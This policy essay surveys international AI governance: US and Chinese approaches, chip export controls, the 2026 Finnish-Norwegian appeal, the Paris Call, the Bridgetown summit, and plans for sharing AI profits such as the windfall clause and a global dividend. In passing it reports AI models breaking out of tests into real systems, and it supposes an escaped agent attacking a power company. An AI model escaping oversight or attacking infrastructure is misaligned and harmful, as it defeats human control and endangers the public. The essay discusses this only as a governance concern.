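At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The administration argues that regulation by committee would slow useful inventions and give rivals influence over American companies. This view has some merit, since UN talks are slow and some governments would gladly use global rules on AI to justify censorship.

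The American objection applies to a world regulator, but the UN's recent proposals are much weaker. A panel of scientists that publishes reports does not take any decisions away from the US government. The US probably also objects because its companies already have most of the technology, so it has little to gain from letting other countries vote on it.

The United States instead offers other countries access to AI through trade. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote the export of complete packages of American chips, models and software. A country that buys one may get better AI than a UN programme could provide, and get it sooner. But the income goes to American companies, and the buyer depends on them for updates and on the US government for permission to buy more.

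China presents itself as a partner to developing countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. China launched it a year later. The organization promises cooperation on development as well as safety, and China says it wants to share its experience and products, especially with poorer countries.

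China's most useful contribution so far is probably its companies' open-weight models. A university in Kenya can download one, adapt it and keep using it whatever Beijing later decides. China also benefits, because engineers who learn on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud services and equipment. But China's offer does not remove the shortage of computing power, because the country has too few advanced chips for its own companies.

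The United States and China have held separate talks with each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the China-US AI dialogue.

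An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and attacks a Chinese electricity firm. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the attack was an accident or an act of the American government. An early warning from Washington could help, if Beijing believed it. The arrangement covers only safety, and it would give a third country no right to the information, even if the same agent had attacked that country's hospitals.

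### Limits on chip exports

The strictest international rules on access to AI are export controls set by individual governments rather than by treaty. In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. The rules also cover many foreign manufacturers, because nearly all such chips depend on American designs, software or machinery. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines, later restricted their own exports.

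The security case for controlling chip sales is that the same chips can train a model to design medicines, find weaknesses in an enemy's software or pick targets for drones. A seller cannot tell which of these a customer will do, and cannot take back a model once the customer has trained it. It is easier to control a few chip suppliers than millions of uses. If advanced AI is as dangerous as its developers believe, a lead of even a year or two might also give a country time to make its systems safe.

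Some evidence suggests that the limits on chip exports to China work. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek released an open-weight model close to the best American ones by making careful use of the weaker chips it could get. The limits also give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024.

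American policy has not followed the security argument consistently. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than those it had been allowed to sell there, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The payment does not make the chip less dangerous if a rival army uses it.

The controls have also threatened to restrict chip sales to countries that the United States does not regard as enemies. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy nothing. Most others, including India, Kenya, Poland and Switzerland, would each have had a standard limit of about 50,000 top chips over three years, with ways for trusted countries and companies to get more. For comparison, the American company xAI had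 about 200,000 chips at one site by the middle of 2025.

For the poorest countries, the price of chips was a bigger obstacle than the limit. At about $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, not counting buildings or electricity. The rule also exempted orders of up to about 1,700 chips, which is more than most African universities could afford. The limit would mainly have held back countries with enough money to build large data centres.

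The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and has since preferred to bargain with individual governments. That November it let state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, the chip controls give countries no guaranteed way to become exempt, because even a country that does everything the US government asks has no right to a licence.

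### The Finnish and Norwegian call

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke out of tests and into real computer systems, and governments outside the two AI powers became more worried. That September, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly, up from about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave these figures in an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*.

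On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal with the leaders of 18 other countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

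Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the IAEA can inspect nuclear sites because countries have signed binding agreements to allow it. The appeal does not require countries to accept inspections, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

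The leaders also said that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. In practice, they asked for every region to have scientific expertise and trusted ways to evaluate AI. This would help Kenya judge whether a foreign model is safe, but would not help it obtain or build a model.

Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the appeal is a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that governments are losing control of companies, not of the technology, and that a global agreement would take years. He says the EU and the United States could instead enforce their existing laws, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. He is right that this would be faster, but it leaves everyone else relying on courts in Europe and America, where governments have shown little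 wish to jail the heads of AI companies.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together political leaders and seven AI companies, some of them by video. Both developers and governments made promises in the resulting Paris Call for AI Security, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' risks, let qualified outsiders test the models and build in ways to shut them down. Developers and governments agreed to collect test results in a public database, except for sensitive findings.

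The governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm in another country. The liability rules could matter a great deal to small states, which now have no easy way to make a foreign AI company pay for damage. But the French communiqué set no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out.

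Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they could sell in a market. If the EU required this, the Paris Call would have a penalty much like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, since few AI companies would want to lose European customers. No government has required it so far.

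### Bridgetown

Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Its closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is a political appeal by the hosts, and Berliner Zeitung found no sign that Washington or Beijing had committed to it. The organisers had expected pledges but had not planned to negotiate an agreement.

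Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. As allAfrica reports, the framework would include:

- shared safety measures and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation of advanced models
- help for countries that cannot do these things alone

Guterres also wants countries to report serious incidents and near misses to one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

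Gill described this as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. It would not be a treaty or a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres told the summit he wanted national approaches to be compatible but was not assuming one model for everyone. A common test would be useful even without a treaty. If thirty countries accepted the same safety assessment, a company would need to pass it only once, and a country without its own testers could rely on the result.

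The deadline is ambitious for the UN. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be able to enforce it and can only advise his successor to make the framework a priority. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. A framework without those two countries could still set conditions for selling AI elsewhere, but it could not control what American laboratories train.

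### What small states want

Mottley complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted Barbados to have, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" for shutting out a company's models in an emergency.

Such a switch would give Barbados some control, but the country has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power. A company might leave rather than change its product for so few customers, so the Caribbean countries would do better to make the demand together. A kill switch protects a country only from AI it no longer wants. A country whose hospitals rely on a foreign model also needs a promise that the supplier will not cut them off without notice.

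Many countries would struggle to notice an attack in time to use the switch. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which Gill cited before the summit, counts 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones. That is roughly six teams per high-income country and one for every four low-income countries.

Safety and access overlap most clearly in language. For example, a model that misreads symptoms described in Yoruba is less useful and more dangerous than the same model in English. Just before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on helping countries test AI in their own languages. According to allAfrica, models can be less safe as well as less capable in African and Caribbean languages, but over 1,000 of these languages already have the foundations needed to catch up.

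Some middle-sized states have the money to build AI models for their own languages. The United Arab Emirates told the Bridgetown summit about Falcon-Emirati, a model it developed for its own dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Most countries with neglected languages have no oil revenue to pay for such a project.

### The proposed fund

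Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help poorer countries pay for skills, data and computing power. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). Nine months later, the Bridgetown text still sought about $3 billion in initial pledges and named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

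Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. The fund's $3 billion target is 0.4% of that, or what the four companies spend in a day and a half. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans, so the share is now smaller. The comparison shows that $3 billion is too little to make poor countries serious competitors. It doesn't show that the companies would give any money away, because they expect to earn back what they spend from customers.

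If $3 billion were split equally between 130 developing countries, each would get about $23 million. That would buy fewer than 600 top chips, at $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, and leave nothing for electricity or staff. The money could achieve much more if it were spent on training people and collecting texts in neglected languages, because a good set of Yoruba medical texts remains useful after today's chips are obsolete.

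The Gates Foundation alone promised $1 billion for access to AI in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars in its headline. The pledge is a third of the UN target, and the UN fund has no donor. But the foundation decides what to pay for, whereas governments could demand seats on the board of a UN fund, as developing countries did with the Multilateral Fund for ozone.

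Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, companies and charities set up regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Sharing saves money if countries need the most chips at different times. Suppose ten countries each use 100 chips for most of the year and 500 for one month, perhaps to forecast storms or train a new language model. They would need 5,000 chips if each bought its own, but only 1,400 if they shared and their busy months didn't overlap.

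But their busy months might coincide, especially in a region where the same storm threatens everyone. The members would need to agree in advance on who goes first, because otherwise the country with the data centre could serve itself first, as India did with Covid vaccines. The pool would also have to replace its chips every few years, and might need a new American export licence each time.

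## Proposals for sharing AI's benefits between countries

The UN's proposed AI fund still has no donors, and most other plans for sharing AI's benefits have not been put into practice. Dennis and colleagues sort these plans by whether a country would receive resources for building AI, access to finished models, or money. Other writers propose giving countries part-ownership of AI companies, or paying them to accept limits on dangerous AI.

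### Chips, people and data

To build its own models, a country needs chips, engineers, data and knowledge of training methods. A donor can ship the chips or rent them for the country in a data centre elsewhere. Renting saves the recipient from building a data centre, but the provider can cut off its access. In either case the companies that own or make the chips have to agree, and in practice so does the American government, which can refuse an export licence.

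Training engineers is cheaper, but they may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Without good jobs at home, some of the benefit of a training programme goes to employers abroad, such as those in California.

Data is easier to share because copying it costs almost nothing. A public trust could, for example, collect recordings in Yoruba and license them to AI developers for a percentage of the resulting revenue. But a developer that expects little revenue from Yoruba speakers may do without the recordings.

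The main weakness of this approach is that the resources are useful only in combination. A university can't train a model with chips but no reliable electricity, or with open data but no chips. Almost no country can make advanced chips, but Dennis and colleagues think developing countries have a better chance of succeeding at packaging chips or running data centres.

### Access to finished models

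AI companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do. In January 2025, no leading AI developer did this. That August, OpenAI launched a subscription in India for 399 rupees a month (less than $5), with lower limits than its $20 plan. It later gave Indian users a free year of the subscription.

No treaty required this, and the company had a commercial reason to do it. Suppose each subscriber costs $3 a month to serve. If one million Indians would pay $20 a month, the company makes $17 million a month. If ten million would pay $5, it makes $20 million. But the $5 plan needs ten times as many chips to earn slightly more. When chips are scarce, the company can earn more by keeping them for customers who pay $20.

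Governments could pay the difference. The US Export-Import Bank lends foreign buyers money to buy American AI, but it approved less than $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023. Such loans also win customers for the lending country's companies.

A country that receives cheap access to AI depends on the supplier to keep providing it. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including Belarus and Venezuela. If a hospital reorganises its work around a foreign model and then loses access, it could be worse off than if it had never used the model. The hospital could reduce this risk by having a second supplier, or by downloading an open-weight model if it had the chips to run one.

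A leading state could also exploit this dependence. Dennis and colleagues describe how it might restrict a technology that other countries could otherwise have bought freely, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions.

### The windfall clause

Money is the most flexible thing to share, because the recipient can spend it on AI or on clean water. The best-known plan for raising it comes from O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI firm would sign a contract, long before it earned enormous profits, to give away a rising share of them if they ever came. The amount depends on the firm's yearly profit before income tax, compared with world output. They suggest these rates as an illustration:

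| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so a firm whose profits equalled 2% of that would make $2.4 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1,080 billion, and $240 billion on the remaining $1,200 billion. In total, it would owe about $251 billion, or roughly 10% of its profits. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, that is about $30 each per year. If the money went only to the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $360 a year, or almost a dollar a day.

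In 2020 the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above the first threshold, which is now about $120 billion. Some AI and chip firms have since passed it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made nearly $160 billion before tax in 2025, and the chip designer Nvidia made more than $130 billion in the year to January 2026. Much of Alphabet's profit comes from advertising, but the clause counts all of a firm's profits. At these rates Alphabet would owe about $400 million, or 5 cents per person worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic each had less than $120 billion in revenue in 2025, and no AI firm is close to the 1% threshold, where large payments begin.

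The clause also raises far less if several firms share the windfall. A single firm with profits equal to 9% of world output would owe about $1.9 trillion. If ten firms split those profits equally, each would stay in the 1% band, and together they would owe only $96 billion. This is a serious flaw because AI income already goes to separate chip designers, cloud companies and model developers.

Each firm would have to agree voluntarily. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would help a firm recruit staff and avoid hostile laws, and that the promise would cost little in advance. In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. They take off a tenth of the value for each year of waiting, which puts the cost of the promise in 2019 at $649 million. The usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. Either sum is small enough for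 a large company's directors to defend to shareholders.

The promise gets more expensive as the windfall gets closer. If a firm had a 10% chance of owing the same amount ten years from now, the promise would cost it about $207 billion today. Signing would have cost companies the least around 2020, but no leading AI company signed.

A firm that had signed might still try to avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract would have to cover the whole group. It could sell its best AI to a firm that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. It is harder to deal with a company that spends nearly all its income on research, because it reports little profit however powerful it becomes.

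### A global dividend

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova considers the windfall clause too weak on its own because firms can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. She proposes a world fund that would pay everyone a regular dividend, starting with the poorest communities. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which the Future of Life Institute began turning into a separate nonprofit in late 2024 to work towards a worldwide minimum income.

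Yelizarova argues that people have a claim on AI's income because companies built their models from public data and accumulated human knowledge. *Democratising AI* (2023) makes a similar case for compensating the people whose work went into training data. Yelizarova suggests a trade in which AI companies get the broad copyright exemptions they want and everyone else gets an income.

Two existing funds show how such a dividend might work. Alaska typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, though the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they grow up.

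But Alaska controls its oil and the Cherokee control their casinos, whereas no world body owns any AI. A global dividend would also need much more money. Paying $1,000 a year to everyone on Earth would cost $8.2 trillion, or about 7% of world output. The $251 billion from the imagined windfall firm would cover 3% of that.

Part of the money could come from companies that replace many of their workers with AI. Yelizarova suggests that AI developers could require these customers to pay into the fund, but a developer that enforced this would lose business to one that did not. *The Intelligence Dividend*, a post on an online forum, proposes a small levy on data centres' electricity use. This use is hard to hide, and the levy would apply equally to open and closed models. But only a data centre's host government could collect it, so the world would depend mainly on the United States and China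 to hand over the money.

The fund would probably also have to forbid people from selling their future AI dividends, because families short of cash might sell them cheaply in a bad year. Something similar happened in the early 1990s, when Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many who needed cash sold theirs cheaply to brokers, whose gains helped create a small group of very rich owners.

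### The setbacks of the global minimum tax

Taxes could reach firms that refuse to sign anything. In a shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) admit that taxation might be the better method overall. But a tax needs a political majority, and governments spend most of their revenue at home.

A recent attempt to tax multinational companies shows how hard this is. In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a plan with two parts. The first would have let a country tax some of the profits that the largest companies make from customers there, even if a company had no office in the country.

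For a company with revenue of $100 billion and profits of $40 billion, the plan would leave the first $10 billion of profit (10% of revenue) alone and let its customers' countries tax a quarter of the remaining $30 billion. A country with 0.1% of the company's sales could tax $7.5 million of profit, which would bring in $2.25 million at a 30% rate. Even this modest sharing needed a treaty that could not take effect without the United States. Governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it.

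The second part of the plan did take effect in many countries, starting in 2024. It set a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a company paid only 5% in a tax haven, its home country could collect the other 10%, and if its home country didn't, other countries where it operated could. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, this left countries little to gain by staying out.

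But the United States was powerful enough to resist. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there, and Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the rule against American companies. In June the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt American companies from both ways of collecting the missing tax, and Congress dropped its plan. In January 2026 a wider group of 147 countries accepted the exemption.

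A country can still apply the 15% minimum tax to profits that American companies report within its borders. This helps Ireland, where many of these companies report large profits, much more than it helps Kenya. A tax on AI profits would face the same resistance, and any government that collected it would still have to be willing to send the money abroad.

### Shares in AI companies

Countries could also get part of the profits by owning shares in the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this central to his proposal in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

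Some shares would give more control than others. In Bostrom's illustration, they carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted common AI rules could buy the others. Some of the thousand-vote shares might go to founders. If a company issued 900 shares with one vote, 90 with ten and 10 with a thousand, holders of the thousand-vote shares would receive 1% of the profits but have about 85% of the votes.

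Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a project owned by the American government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people.

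The comparison is fair, but both figures are close to the maximum, while an equal global dividend would score 0. Investors also have to pay for their shares. A government that spends $1 billion on AI shares has $1 billion less for schools, and gains only if those shares do better than its other investments would have. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, although Norway has less than 0.1% of the world's people, and Malawi has no such fund. Charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor, as Bostrom suggests, but they would need donors to fund the purchases.

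The plan's main advantage is that it needs little new agreement. Bostrom calls it basically the status quo, and says he is not strongly convinced that it is right. Its main weakness is that the host government could undermine it. The United States could let foreign shareholders collect dividends while forbidding the company to sell them its best AI, or it could break its promise and seize the company. Bostrom proposes putting data centres in several countries, so that those countries could retaliate by seizing them.

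### A joint international project

Governments could instead develop advanced AI together, and the usual models are CERN and Intelsat. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, which contribute according to their national income and have one vote each. It publishes its results for anyone to use. Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, gave countries votes according to how much they used them, so the United States had the most influence.

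Forethought, a research organisation, prefers the Intelsat model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* because the leading country might accept it. Forethought would give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and design it to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A real monopoly would require the United States and China to stop all rival projects, including those of their own companies.

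CERN is a poor model for an international AI project, partly because it costs its members so little. It spends roughly $1.5 billion a year, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest more than that each day in 2026. CERN's members can also share everything they find, because particle physics has few immediate military or commercial uses. Bostrom doubts that an AI project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets or move fast enough to compete.

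An AI project might be more dangerous if it succeeds than if it fails. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AI far beyond human ability might disarm every army and stop anyone else from building a rival. This is speculative, but if it happened, the project's governing board would effectively rule the world, and countries outside the project would have no vote.

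Supporters can reply that a single company or government with the same technology would be worse, since the members of a joint project would watch one another. But if one country has more than half the votes and a simple majority decides, the other members can watch it but not stop it. Requiring a large majority for dangerous uses, and giving several countries the means to shut the system down, would help. The objection is much weaker against a shared pool of chips, because members that dislike how it is run can leave and buy computing power elsewhere.

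### Paying countries to accept limits

*Sharing the AI Windfall* presents sharing as a trade that could benefit the United States as well as the recipients. Other countries would receive money or access to AI, and in return they would adopt safety rules and stop dangerous models from spreading. The United States might also gain a large enough lead to slow down for safety tests. The post compares this with the Marshall Plan, under which American aid rebuilt western Europe after the Second World War and gained the United States allies and customers. The offer also resembles the nuclear bargain, except that countries would receive AI instead of reactors.

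If a country has no advanced AI of its own, the United States could offer it monitored access to a model one to three generations old, which might still be better than anything the country could buy. China would have to give up much more. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that China would probably want a share of power, such as a say in how the United States uses its best models, not just benefits that Washington could later take away.

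The kind of benefit the leader offers matters as much as the amount. For example, a country that is behind might be able to spend $40 billion for a 10% chance of winning a prize worth $1 trillion. On average it would gain $60 billion by trying, so a payment of more than $60 billion should persuade it not to. If it thinks the leader has only a 50% chance of keeping its word, the offer must exceed $120 billion. But if the leader shares technology that doubles the country's chance of winning, its average gain from trying rises to $160 billion, which gives it more reason to compete. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition that show a similar risk.

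The problem with this approach as a way to share benefits is that the leading states would pay the countries they need most. Taiwan makes advanced chips, so it could get a generous offer. Malawi has no realistic prospect of building dangerous AI, so the leading states would have little reason to pay it not to. Paying for restraint could even encourage countries to start dangerous projects just to be paid to stop.

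### Sharing without spreading dangerous capabilities

The more control a country has over an AI model, the harder it is for anyone else to prevent misuse. Nobody can reliably block harmful requests to a downloaded open-weight model. A supplier that runs the model itself can refuse such requests, but it can also monitor what people ask and end the service. Access through a supplier is therefore the safest way to share AI, but it does the least to make countries independent.

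Some options avoid part of this conflict. A tool that only identifies crop diseases is much less dangerous than a general model. Cloud companies can check whether customers are using donated computing time to train a powerful new model. Countries can also share what AI produces. A clinic can use a vaccine without having the model that designed it, though a patent might keep the price high.

Withholding AI for safety reasons will also do little to stop its spread unless the few countries that can build the most dangerous models all withhold them. In 2025 open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so a country that the United States turns away can probably use a Chinese open-weight model with no safety conditions.

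Poor countries also have reason to want such limits, because an engineered disease or a large cyberattack could hurt them most. They have weaker hospitals and fewer security experts. But if the leading states alone decide what is dangerous, they can also withhold AI that threatens only their companies' profits. A fairer agreement would list the forbidden capabilities in advance, let an independent body judge disputes, and state what countries get in return for accepting these limits.

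### Whether sharing would slow innovation

Giving chips to poorer countries leaves fewer for the leading developers, which could delay new medicines and other inventions that everyone wants. The delay might be short. If a developer's computing power triples every year, giving up 5% of it sets the developer back by about 17 days. Giving up half would set it back by more than seven months.

Firms can share profits and still have an incentive to earn them. Under the windfall clause, the imagined firm with profits of $2.4 trillion would keep almost 90% of them before tax, and at least half of any additional profit. But a firm that had not signed could invest more and overtake it, which is a reason to bind all large firms at once. If sharing profits did slow AI development, people who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe would welcome some delay.

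### Promises made before the profits exist

A company risks little by promising to share huge profits it may never make, but if it does make them, it has a strong incentive to get out of the promise. OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns, for example, lasted only six years. A binding contract with an outside charity would have been harder to undo, because the charity could have sued.

Countries have fewer ways to enforce promises to one another. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests building trust through small steps that each side can reverse, or giving a third party valuable assets that a country would lose if it cheated. But it warns that these methods could fail if advanced AI made one country so rich and secure that no penalty could hurt it.

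This is a strong reason to transfer something before that happens. A fund that already owned 2% of an AI company's shares would receive 2% of any dividends the company paid, without relying on voluntary donations. It would still depend on the company to pay dividends and on the courts of the company's home country to protect its shares.
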